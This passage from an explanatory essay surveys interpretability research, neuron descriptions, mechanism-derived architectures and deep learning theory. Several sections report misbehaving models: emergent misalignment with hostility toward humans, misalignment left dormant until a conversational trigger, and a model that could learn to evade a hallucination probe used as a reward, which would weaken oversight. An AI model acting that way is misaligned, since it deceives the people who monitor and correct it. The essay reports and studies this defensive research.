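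Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, had a similar objection. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought it defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. He also raised a concern that better labels would not resolve. In the Hindustan Times' account, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

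*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the technical paper that Cammarata had promised, came out on November 10. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters. AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. A separate model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. The agents could also use the descriptions to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. A description made up to fit a handful of old examples would probably fail that test.

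Even 95% accuracy can leave many false alarms. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and predictions based on its description are wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires. Someone using the description would mistakenly flag about 50 of the other 999 passages, so only about one flag in 50 would be correct. Many neurons fire more often, and the real error rates may differ between the two kinds of passage, but accuracy alone isn't enough to determine how well someone could monitor a neuron from its description.

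Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each pass through the model, and the loss rose by 2.9%. They call this effect modest, which is fair for such a drastic intervention, but it's large by the standards of training, where developers need far more computation to lower the loss by that much. The descriptions are most accurate for the strongest activations, which also matter most to the model's performance. When the team replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description, this repaired 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible replacement would.

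The paper concludes, more cautiously than the essay, that most neurons have a single role or one role that far outweighs the rest, and that some are genuinely polysemantic. One neuron that responds to Colorado occasionally responds to tornadoes. The paper also changes the question from whether the texts that activate a neuron resemble one another to how many different computations the neuron takes part in. This answers part of Nanda's complaint about definitions, but not his worry about combinations.

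Other tools still find more meanings per neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that breaks a neuron's activity into separate conditions and groups similar ones. In one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one version found about five groups per neuron. One neuron had a group for causation and another for prepositions. Cammarata might call these branches of one job. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) had already found clear examples of both single-meaning neurons and superposition in language models, so the dispute is mostly about how common each is.

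### A structure predicted in advance

In nearly all this work, researchers start with a trained network and look for a description that fits. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues first calculated what should be inside the network and then looked for it.

Their training data came from an artificial source with hidden states that affect which symbol it produces next. The best way to predict such a source is to track the probability of each hidden state. Suppose a source has two states, A and B. It produces a 1 nine times in ten in state A and one time in ten in state B. After each symbol, it has a 10% chance of switching states. Someone who starts out thinking both states equally likely and sees a 1 should think state A 90% likely, or 82% after allowing for a switch. A second 1 raises the 82% to 88%, again allowing for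 a switch. The probabilities of the hidden states are together called a *belief state*.

A belief state is a point on a line when there are two hidden states and a point in a triangle when there are three. For the main source that Shai and colleagues used, which has three, the possible points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers trained a small transformer only to predict the next symbol, then looked for the best linear map from its internal activity to the triangle. The mapped activity reproduced the fractal, and the shape emerged gradually over training.

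Shai and colleagues also tested whether this pattern merely reflected differences in predictions of the next symbol. They used a source for which some different beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol and differ only in their predictions for later ones. The trained network still represented these beliefs differently, although the researchers had to combine activity from several layers to see the difference.

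An ideal observer updates its belief one symbol at a time, but a transformer's attention processes all the earlier symbols at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues have since changed the theory's equations to account for this, in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025). They could then predict the attention pattern and the intermediate shapes in a one-layer transformer, as well as the end result. Other researchers have found the predicted geometry in recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time.

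This is much stronger evidence than a label someone thought of after looking at a neuron, because a complicated fractal leaves little room for reinterpretation. But Shai and colleagues could calculate the fractal only because they had built the source of the data. Nobody can write down the hidden states behind ordinary English. A linear map also shows only that the information is present in the network's activity, and further experiments are needed to show that the network uses it.

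### What the percentages count

Researchers have published several very different percentages for how much of a trained model they can explain, and people tend to compare these figures even though they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B | Whether someone can name one main job | Whether the name predicts anything new |
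| 95% accuracy for neuron descriptions | Whether a description predicts strong firing | What weak activations and combinations do |
| 50% of prompts in circuit tracing | Whether a substitute picks the same next token | Whether it does so for the same reasons |
| A quarter of prompts in circuit tracing | Whether researchers found a graph satisfying | The other three quarters, and the error terms |
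| 95% of the variation in modular addition | Whether a formula reproduces the network's output scores | The small remainder |

A high score on one measure doesn't imply a high score on another. For example, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The neuron promotes the word "John" for prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel and about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. A researcher could have a description good enough to predict the neuron's activity and still not know how it affects the model's answer.

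Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that adds unrelated concepts in different contexts would still pass this test if it added only one at a time, so the result is not necessarily better than 90%. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent related concepts, so a researcher can interpret them individually, but no single neuron contains the fact.

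*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides explaining a network into three steps: splitting it into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. Researchers haven't agreed on what the parts should be. The total depends on whether they count neurons, autoencoder features or groups of weights, so "half of the parts" has no fixed meaning. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* also questions the assumption that a large enough catalog of features would fully describe a model. Even if a network does compute with separate features, many of them may not match any human concept.

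A list of a model's parts also doesn't explain how they interact. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and Nanda's example of pointed objects and socks involves only one of them. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, has about 1.6 million neurons, each with two poles. If the share of poles that Cammarata's team has not understood, 2% to 4%, were the same in this model, between 65,000 and 130,000 poles would be unexplained.

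Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center gives by far the lowest figure. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), he wrote in response to the essay that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. This need not contradict the 90%, because Hilton's organization wants explanations that predict a network's failures at least as well as testing does. Naming a neuron's main function falls far short of that standard, and of the proofs that Gross and colleagues gave for much smaller networks.

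## Has knowledge of a model's internals produced better models?

Even a partial explanation can help developers decide what to change. James Watt improved the steam engine with only a partial explanation of how it worked. But papers on neural networks often present an improvement together with an explanation of why it works, so the explanation can seem to have led to the improvement even when it didn't.

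Two tests help identify cases where knowledge of a model's internals led to a better model. The first is whether researchers knew the mechanism before they made the change. SwiGLU fails this test because explanations of why it works came years later. The second is whether the change worked better than a simpler method that researchers could have devised without knowing the mechanism.

### From induction heads to new layers

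After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a language model will usually predict "sat". Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads, the attention heads that make this kind of prediction, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). In an early layer, another head marks each word with the word before it, so "sat" carries the mark "cat". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "cat" finds the word with that mark and raises the probability of "sat". Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads play a major role in how models of all sizes use information from their prompts.

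*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a direct test on artificial sequences. When the researchers switched off all induction heads, the performance of models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

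Induction heads gave designers a specific ability to aim for. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models avoid this by reading from left to right with a memory of fixed size, but they were worse at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) used two small tests to find out why. In the induction test, a model has to repeat whatever followed a special symbol earlier in the sequence. In the recall test, it sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and has to answer "2" when it sees "a" again.

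Two existing state space layers did badly, so the team designed a new one, H3, to do what they could not:

output = *Q* × long memory of (*V* × short memory of *K*)

*Q*, *K* and *V* are three transformed copies of the input. Suppose the text contains "a 3". When the model reads "3", the short memory holds the previous token, "a", so the first multiplication can store "3" in the long memory. When "a" appears again, the second multiplication retrieves the "3".

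| Layer | Induction test | Recall test | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

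H3 meets the timing criterion, and it clearly improved on earlier layers of its kind. Fu and colleagues also built a hybrid of H3 and two attention layers, which reached 19.6 and beat the ordinary transformer. But Gated State Spaces, which had failed both tests, reached 19.8 with two attention layers. A developer who had never heard of induction heads could therefore have got nearly all of the hybrid's advantage just by keeping those two layers.

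### The recall test was too easy

A year later, *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) found that H3 and similar layers still trailed attention on ordinary text, even though they had passed the recall test. On average, 82% of the gap came from 6.4% of tokens. These tokens completed word pairs that had already appeared in the same text but were uncommon in the training data, such as a first name and surname. On such tokens, a 70-million-parameter model with attention beat a model without attention that was 20 times larger.

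The test had required one recall per sequence, from a small vocabulary, but real text requires many recalls at varying distances. When Arora and colleagues put several questions in each sequence, attention layers 64 units wide still solved the task at every length tested, up to 512 tokens. The other layers passed 90% accuracy only if they were at least as wide as the sequence was long. They needed this width because they combine tokens at fixed distances, while the distance back to a name's last appearance varies from text to text.

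If this explanation is right and recall is the main problem, a model should need attention only at tokens that have appeared before. The team took a model built from convolutions, which combine tokens at fixed distances, and added three attention layers that worked only at selected tokens.

| Model | Perplexity, about 150 million parameters | Perplexity, about 360 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
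| Attention in every layer | 11.01 | 9.44 |
| Convolutions only | 12.90 | 11.01 |
| Attention added at random tokens | 12.13 | 12.94 |
| Attention added at repeated tokens | 11.06 | 9.54 |
| Attention added at tokens the model learns to pick | 11.06 | 9.59 |
| Attention added at all tokens | 9.57 | 8.59 |

As predicted, attention at repeated tokens closed more than 90% of the gap at both model sizes, while attention at random tokens did not. But the method in the last row of the table, which requires no theory of recall, performed best. For texts of 2,048 tokens, it needed only 6% more computation than selective attention in the smaller model and 1% more in the larger one. Selective attention would save more computation on longer texts.

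Poli, Thomas and colleagues used tests like these to screen designs in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024). They ran 21 small designs through six tasks, including recall, copying and compression, each taking minutes of training. To check the results, they trained more than 500 language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The best new designs had up to 20% lower perplexity than leading existing ones for the same computation. Scores on the small tasks tracked perplexity well among variants of one layer, but less reliably across different kinds of layer. Interpretability research had helped the team decide what to test for, but they still found the best designs by experiment, including that a quarter of the layers should use attention.

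### Canon layers

Allen-Zhu (2025) argues in *Physics of Language Models* that training small language models on ordinary text, the obvious alternative to using artificial tasks, is a poor way to compare architectures. When a model with 1.3 billion parameters is trained on 100 billion tokens, a different random start or a reshuffling of the data can move test scores by 2 to 4 points, which is more than many real improvements raise them.

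Allen-Zhu instead trained small models on five artificial tasks, each meant to isolate one skill. One task measures depth of reasoning. The model gets a scrambled list of links, such as A to B and B to C, and must name the item *k* links after a given one without writing down intermediate steps.

The experiments drew attention to a wasteful feature of transformers. A token can get information from its immediate neighbor only through attention, which is built to search the whole text. The first step of an induction head is exactly this kind of short-range copying. A Canon layer does it directly, by adding a weighted sum of the current token's activity and that of the three tokens before it:

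new *h*ₜ = *h*ₜ + *w*₀*h*ₜ + *w*₁*h*ₜ₋₁ + *w*₂*h*ₜ₋₂ + *w*₃*h*ₜ₋₃

Here *h*ₜ is the activity at position *t*, and training adjusts the weights *w*. On the artificial tasks, Canon layers improved reasoning depth by 200% to 400%. Even random weights worked well, so access to neighboring positions apparently matters more than how the layer combines them.

In ordinary training at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the benefit was mostly lost in the noise. A follow-up paper under the same title, Allen-Zhu (2026), reports 64 much longer runs, the largest of which cost about $100,000 each. Canon layers raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter transformer on the MMLU exam from 60.6% to 62.4%. The model matched the standard transformer's final score after about 28% fewer tokens. Each step took 2% to 3% longer, so the saving in time would be about 26%. At every size, the worst run with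 Canon layers had a higher average over 13 tests than the best run without them. (These models also used a different method of encoding word order, so the layers may not deserve all the credit.)

The small-task results had also predicted that Canon layers would narrow the gap between two recurrent layers. Gated DeltaNet, which has an elaborate rule for correcting its memory, normally beats the simpler gated linear attention. Once both had Canon layers, their average scores were within 0.3 points of each other at every size. Much of the elaborate rule's benefit may therefore have come from mixing neighboring tokens.

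The skill that improved most on the artificial tasks barely appeared in the large models. Allen-Zhu gave the models the birth years of three people, stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and adding irrelevant text removed most of that advantage. A layer that is better at following such links is of little use if the training text seldom requires it. Allen-Zhu recommends putting reasoning examples into the training data much earlier.

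Canon layers only partly pass the timing test, because Allen-Zhu started from performance on controlled tasks rather than from a circuit in a trained model. They outperform the standard transformer, but people had already found similar layers in other ways. One example is H3's short memory, which later recurrent layers copied. Primer, a transformer that Google researchers found by automated search in 2021, also mixes neighboring tokens inside attention. Using the controlled tasks, Allen-Zhu found that such mixing also helps at several other points in the network. Two far larger open models, Inkling and Marin, have since included short convolutions of their own.

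### Attention sinks and gates

Attention has another odd feature, which researchers noticed by looking inside trained models. The weights that a head gives to earlier tokens can't be negative and must add up to 1. Even when none of those tokens is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere, and in practice much of it goes to the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an *attention sink*. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found that an average of 46.7% of the attention went to the first token in a 15-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen team.

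The Qwen team's remedy multiplies a head's output by a gate:

gated output = output × σ(*xW*)

where *x* is the layer's input at the current token, *W* is a table of weights, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gate near 0 lets the head contribute almost nothing, so it no longer needs a harmless place to put its attention.

The team found the gate by comparing more than 30 variants, with gates in five positions, and analyzed the best ones afterward. They did not deduce it from the sink, as that account suggests. They think the gate helps because it adds a nonlinear step between two tables of weights that would otherwise act as one, and because it shuts off information irrelevant to the current token. Their measurements make it possible to check how much the sink matters.

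| Gate on the attention output | Perplexity | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| Separate for each head | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| Shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% |
| Separate, but never below 0.5 | 5.900 | 45.1% |

The gate in the last row can't shut anything off and barely changed the sink, yet it produced nearly half of the full improvement. The shared gate produced 85% of it with a large sink still in place. Removing the sink is therefore probably not the main reason for the lower perplexity, though it may matter more for long texts. Qiu and colleagues extended another pair of models to 128,000 tokens, four times their training length. The two scored nearly the same within the training length, but at 128,000 tokens the gated model scored 58.8 on a test of long-text skills and the ordinary one 31.7. The researchers say they have no rigorous explanation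 for this.

The gate compares well with adding more attention heads. A version with a single number per head added 1.6 million parameters and brought perplexity down to 5.792, while extra heads added 201 million parameters and brought it down only to 5.953. The Qwen work fails on timing, but an earlier paper does better. Bondarenko and colleagues had traced extreme values inside transformers to heads that were learning to do nothing, and in 2023 they proposed gates to prevent them. They wanted models that were easier to compress, and tested the idea on smaller networks such as BERT. The mechanism did suggest this design, but only a broad search showed that the same idea improves large language models, and where to put the gate.

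### Steering a model while it trains

Knowledge of internals could also help developers control what a model learns. Much of the research on this concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave worse in general. For example, it may start expressing hostility to humans.

Anthropic's persona vectors, from 2025, are one response. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of a trait in words. Researchers collect the model's internal activity when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, and subtract one average from the other:

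persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Subtracting this vector while someone uses the model suppresses the trait. To prevent a trait from developing, developers *add* the vector during fine-tuning. Suppose the training examples push the model's activity 5 units in the "evil" direction. Ordinary training changes the parameters until they produce this shift. If developers add the 5 units themselves, fitting the examples no longer requires changing the parameters in that direction, and the shift disappears when developers remove the vector after training.

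Concept ablation fine-tuning, also from 2025, does the reverse. Researchers look for directions that stand for unwanted concepts and remove them from the activity *x* during training:

new *x* = *x* − (*x*·*d*)*d*

where *d* is the unwanted direction, with length 1, and *x*·*d* measures how much of it is present. Training then can't reduce the loss by using that concept. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a milder version, which penalizes the model only when fine-tuning strengthens certain chosen features.

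Both 2025 methods meet the timing test, because the direction each one adds or removes had to be found first. Concept ablation also had a large effect. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), it cut emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models and balanced safety and task performance better than the alternatives its developers tried.

But developers can use simpler methods that don't require looking inside the model, such as penalizing it for drifting from the original model's outputs or mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Concept ablation needs a sparse autoencoder for each model and people to interpret its features. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends stopping training earlier instead, which the researchers tested on models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They caution that it's hard to compare the methods directly, because nobody had tested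 the other methods on more than two models.

The closest alternative to persona vectors is a simple instruction. Developers tell the model "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during fine-tuning and drop the instruction afterward. The instruction supplies the trait from outside, as the vector does. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that this sentence substantially reduced emergent misalignment in several settings. In GPT-4.1-mini, it fell from about 20% to 3%. A second 2025 paper with the same main title recommends the technique over internal steering because it requires changing only the prompts.

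Both kinds of intervention can reduce a model's abilities. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) says that persona vectors and inoculation make a model learn the narrow behavior in its training data less well, which is a drawback if the developer wanted that behavior. The researchers knew of no method that reliably prevented emergent misalignment without serious downsides.

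*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that inoculation has a weakness too, because it can leave bad behavior in place until something in the conversation triggers it. In one small experiment that the paper cites, the instructions that best prevented misalignment were also its strongest triggers when reused later. The paper does not test persona vectors, so an internal method might still prove safer in this respect.

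### Using internal signals as a reward

Goodfire wants this kind of control to become routine. Its early 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, describes current training as expensive guess-and-check. The company wants to inspect what a model is about to learn from each example and let the model learn only part of that.

The essay's example is a text that does arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. Training on many such texts makes a model better at arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate. Goodfire compared the gradient with the directions of known features and found that the update would strengthen the features for arithmetic and pirate speech, along with those for encouraging language and for phrases that begin with "So". Simply deleting the pirate part of the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns to produce the same speech another way. Goodfire says it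 has algorithms that avoid this.

Its main early result concerns hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. Goodfire trained a probe to detect them from the model's internal activity, and used the probe's output as a reward in reinforcement learning. This could teach the model to change its activity so that the probe misses the hallucinations. To prevent this, the company ran the probe on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text, so the new model could influence the probe only through that text. According to the essay, this kept working over billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the new model's own activity. Goodfire published the work as *Features as Rewards* in February 2026.

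Even with a frozen copy, a model could learn to write falsehoods that the copy's activity doesn't reveal. The essay also gives no figures comparing the probe with the obvious simpler method, a grader that only reads the text.

The online discussion *goodfire and training on interpretability* raises the more general objection that training a model against an interpretability technique eventually ruins the technique. Developers would then lose an independent way to check whether a finished model is safe. Goodfire suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. That helps only if the two sets fail in different ways, and two probes that read the same layer may well miss the same problems. But one participant in the discussion argues that some AI designs could safely connect interpretability to a reward, and compares this to compassion in the human brain.

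### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

The strongest evidence against relying on detailed explanations comes from researchers who had spent years producing them. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would one day be useful for difficult safety work, they should already be useful for something. The team tested this on detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised with tricks not seen in training. The test also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to count the words in a dangerous question.

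The team compared the detector with a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight and adds up the results. Training sets the weights from labeled examples, so nobody has to know what the numbers mean. The team expected a detector that used only a few meaningful features to be less likely to rely on coincidences in the training data, and so to do better on new tricks.

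The linear probe did better instead, and was nearly perfect even on the new tricks. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One based on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new tricks. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activity, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

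The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless training examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team fixed this before comparing the detectors. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could identify such flaws about as well.

Smith and colleagues made sparse autoencoders a lower priority and moved to other subjects, such as comparing models before and after training and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. They suspected that the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders, though they didn't think the tools were useless. Later evidence is consistent with that suspicion. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered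 only 9% of those features.

The result shows that developers can get a useful signal from a model's internals without an explanation of them. It is no reason to ignore the internals, since the winning method reads them too. The probes that Google tested for Gemini, described earlier, also provide a signal without an explanation.

### Which designs came from a mechanism?

| Case | Did the mechanism come first? | How did it compare with a simpler method? |
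|---|---|---|
| H3 | Yes | An older layer did almost as well once both had some attention |
| Attention at repeated tokens | Yes | Attention at all tokens did better for slightly more computation |
| Canon layers | Partly, through artificial tasks | Beat the standard transformer, though automated search had found a relative |
| Gated attention | Not for the Qwen team, but yes for Bondarenko and colleagues | Beat adding more heads |
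| Persona vectors | Yes | A one-sentence instruction works in a similar way and is easier to use |
| Concept ablation | Yes | Large effect, but no direct comparison with stopping early |
| Probe as a reward | Yes | No figures in Goodfire's essay |

H3, attention at repeated tokens, persona vectors and concept ablation are the clearest cases of designs derived from a mechanism. In each case, researchers could explain beforehand why the change should work, and it did, but none of the four has clearly beaten the best simple alternative. With Canon layers, gated attention in large language models and Poli's hybrids, researchers had at most a rough idea of what was missing and used experiments to choose among many candidates. These three designs produced larger gains in general ability than the first four.

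Researchers also had to settle much of the derived designs by experiment. The theory of recall explains why a model needs some attention, but not why a quarter of the layers is the right amount. The method for finding a persona vector gives a direction for every layer, and researchers choose the layer by testing which has the strongest effect.

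## Is a theory of neural networks attainable?

Developers could skip many of these experiments if they had a general theory of how networks train. Simon and colleagues argue that one is emerging, and they cite five kinds of evidence:

- simplified networks whose training researchers can solve exactly
- limits, such as infinite width, in which large networks become easier to analyze
- simple laws that connect measured quantities, such as loss and computation
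- hyperparameters whose effects researchers can separate from the rest of training
- regularities that very different networks share

Scaling laws and the edge of stability are the main examples of simple laws, and muP is the main success with hyperparameters. The case for a general theory also depends on whether simplified networks resemble real ones.

### A network that learns the strongest patterns first

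The best-known solvable case is the deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear functions between them. Rahimi and Recht used one in their demonstration.

Suppose such a network has to learn the properties of various living things. The distinction between animals and plants affects many properties at once, so it forms a strong pattern in the data. The difference between a robin and a canary affects only a few and forms a weak one. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that, under the right conditions, the network learns each pattern independently of the others. In a two-layer network, each pattern has two weights, as in that demonstration, and training has to raise their product, *u*, to the pattern's strength, *s*. If the loss is (*s* − *u*)² and the two weights start out equal, each step changes *u* by about

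4η × *u* × (*s* − *u*)

where η is the learning rate. The factor *u* makes the start slow, because changing one weight has little effect while the other is close to zero. Early on, *u* grows exponentially at a rate proportional to *s*, so the strong pattern pulls ahead. With strengths of 4 and 1, a learning rate of 0.001, and *u* starting at 0.001 for both, the network learns the following shares of each pattern:

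| Training steps | Strong pattern | Weak pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 42% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 75% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 99% |

A network with a single layer would learn both patterns at the same rate, reaching about 63% after 500 steps. The order therefore comes from having more than one layer. Nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before more complicated ones. This may help them on new data, since many of the weak patterns in a training set are coincidences.

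The exact solution requires infinitely small steps, carefully chosen starting weights, and inputs that are uncorrelated and equally variable. Real training meets none of these conditions. A deep linear network also can compute only what a single table of weights can. If the inputs were words, each word's effect on the output would be the same whatever the other words were, so the network couldn't learn that "not" reverses the meanings of "good" and "bad".

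In the other main solvable case, the parameters hardly move from their starting values. The network can handle combinations like "not good", but it never develops new internal features. The first open problem on Simon and colleagues' list is to find a general solvable model that can do both.

### Infinite networks and shared regularities

Whether a very wide network learns features depends on how the designer scales its output. Suppose the network adds up contributions from *n* units, and training has to change the output by 1. If the designer divides the sum by √*n*, each contribution has to change by only 1/√*n*, which is 0.01 for 10,000 units. The units in a very wide network therefore hardly change, and the network learns no new features. If the designer divides by *n* instead, each contribution has to change by 1 at any width, so the network keeps learning features. Early theorists mostly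 studied networks that divide by √*n*, and muP came out of work on networks that divide by *n*.

Many theorists assume that real networks roughly approximate infinite ones, much as a weather model divides a continuous atmosphere into a grid. Simon and colleagues call this the *Discretization Hypothesis* and say it would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that a network couldn't get any other way. Nobody has proved the hypothesis or even stated it precisely.

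Different neural networks sometimes share striking regularities. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. In a trained image classifier, the final layer's activity for images in the same category clusters tightly around one point, and the points for different categories end up equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. Language models and vision models also appear to represent things more similarly as they improve, but a 2026 study cited by Simon and colleagues found that this apparent trend depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

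These regularities suggest that there is something simple to explain, but they are weaker evidence that anyone will explain it. Theorists have a good explanation for the equally spaced points, for example, but the scaling exponents of large models are known only from measurement.

### Chan's objections

In *Quick paper review* (April 2026), Lawrence Chan accepts that there may well be some theory, but doubts that it will be broad or useful. He argues that, apart from muP, theorists have mostly explained what experiments had already shown. He also thinks the reviewed paper's title overstates what it offers, since learning mechanics leaves out the algorithms inside particular networks and nobody could use it to audit a model.

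The complaint that theory only explains results afterward is fair for gated layers and batch normalization. It is less fair for the scaling exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues calculated from text, or for CompleteP, a working rule of a kind that earlier theory had ruled out. But there are few such cases, and most involve models much smaller than the leading ones.

Chan partly changed his mind within days, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had thought of muP as the work of one brilliant person, Greg Yang. When he reread the literature, he found that Yang had built on earlier research at Google into how signals travel through random networks before training. A research tradition with cumulative progress and confirmed predictions is a better sign than an isolated success, because other people can continue it. Chan still considered a stronger theory "far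 from established". It would have to explain why trained networks do well on new data, why particular architectures work, and which features a network learns.

In the comments on another of his posts, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, Chan and a reader compared the field's understanding of neural networks to physicists' understanding of the sun in the mid-1930s. Physicists by then knew what the sun was made of, had good reason to think it ran on the fusion of hydrogen into helium, and could relate a star's mass to its brightness. Chan thinks scaling laws resemble the relation between mass and brightness, but that researchers have only rudimentary ideas about what makes trained networks capable.

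He also mentions Lord Kelvin, who calculated in the 19th century that the sun was about 20 million years old, although biologists had evidence for hundreds of millions. Kelvin didn't know about nuclear energy, and more work on the same theory wouldn't have corrected his answer. Chan therefore wants new theories of deep learning either to offer a comparably new insight or to produce interesting experimental results. The comparison isn't exact, because people wrote the rules of training and there is no undiscovered force. But researchers may still lack the right concepts. They have no agreed mathematical definition of a feature, for example, even though much of interpretability depends on the idea.

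### Is the missing piece a theory of data?

In the 2016 paper that the title of Chan's post refers to, Zhang and colleagues trained image networks on pictures with random labels, so a frog might be labeled "truck". The networks memorized these labels almost perfectly, and it took them only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as learning the correct ones.

Theorists had hoped to prove that networks do well on new images because their architecture and training procedure lead them to simple solutions. But Zhang's team used the same architecture and procedure with correct labels and with random ones, and a network that has learned random labels can only guess on new images. A guarantee based only on architecture and procedure must hold for that network too, so with ten categories, the accuracy it guarantees can't exceed 10%, even for a network trained on the correct labels.

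One reader of *Quick paper review* argued that theorists should concentrate on data. Theories of training have become sophisticated but still explain little about leading language models, which the reader took as a sign that the missing complexity is in the data. Writing Ruby is obviously more like writing Python than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled method for calculating that similarity given only a way to compute the loss on each task. With a good theory of data, researchers might be able to calculate it and predict which skills a model would transfer from one task to another.

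Chan replied that the 2016 experiment had already shown, without ten more years of mathematics, that data matter. He added that the learner matters too, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. He also asked why a theory of data should be useful if theories of training had not been, and why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation exists.

Simon and colleagues think researchers need both kinds of theory, and the work on scaling exponents supports this view. Cagnetta and colleagues calculate the exponent from the text and an assumption about how models learn, so a network that doesn't fit the assumption could have a different exponent on the same text.

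### Can a trained network have a short explanation?

Even with good theories of training and data, people might not be able to understand the finished network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without losing, but nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, even though people have long tried to explain the game in books.

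Lillicrap and Kording think the difficulty comes from the world itself. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that the ones in a famous song are red. No principle would let anyone derive these facts, so a network with as much knowledge as a person must store an enormous number of them. They also suggest that someone with a good description of the network could write it directly as a program, without training it.

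Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a similar argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person could keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short explanation were enough, they argue, developers could probably build a far smaller model that did the same job. A summary also leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead of individual neurons and circuits.

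A network's size is a poor guide to how complicated its computation is. A network that adds numbers modulo 113 has more than 200,000 parameters, but one line of trigonometry describes most of what it does. Researchers might also be able to explain how a language model stores and retrieves facts without listing the facts, just as a paragraph can explain how to look up a number in a phone book without listing the numbers. This would fail if retrieval had as many exceptions as there are facts, and nobody knows yet whether it does.

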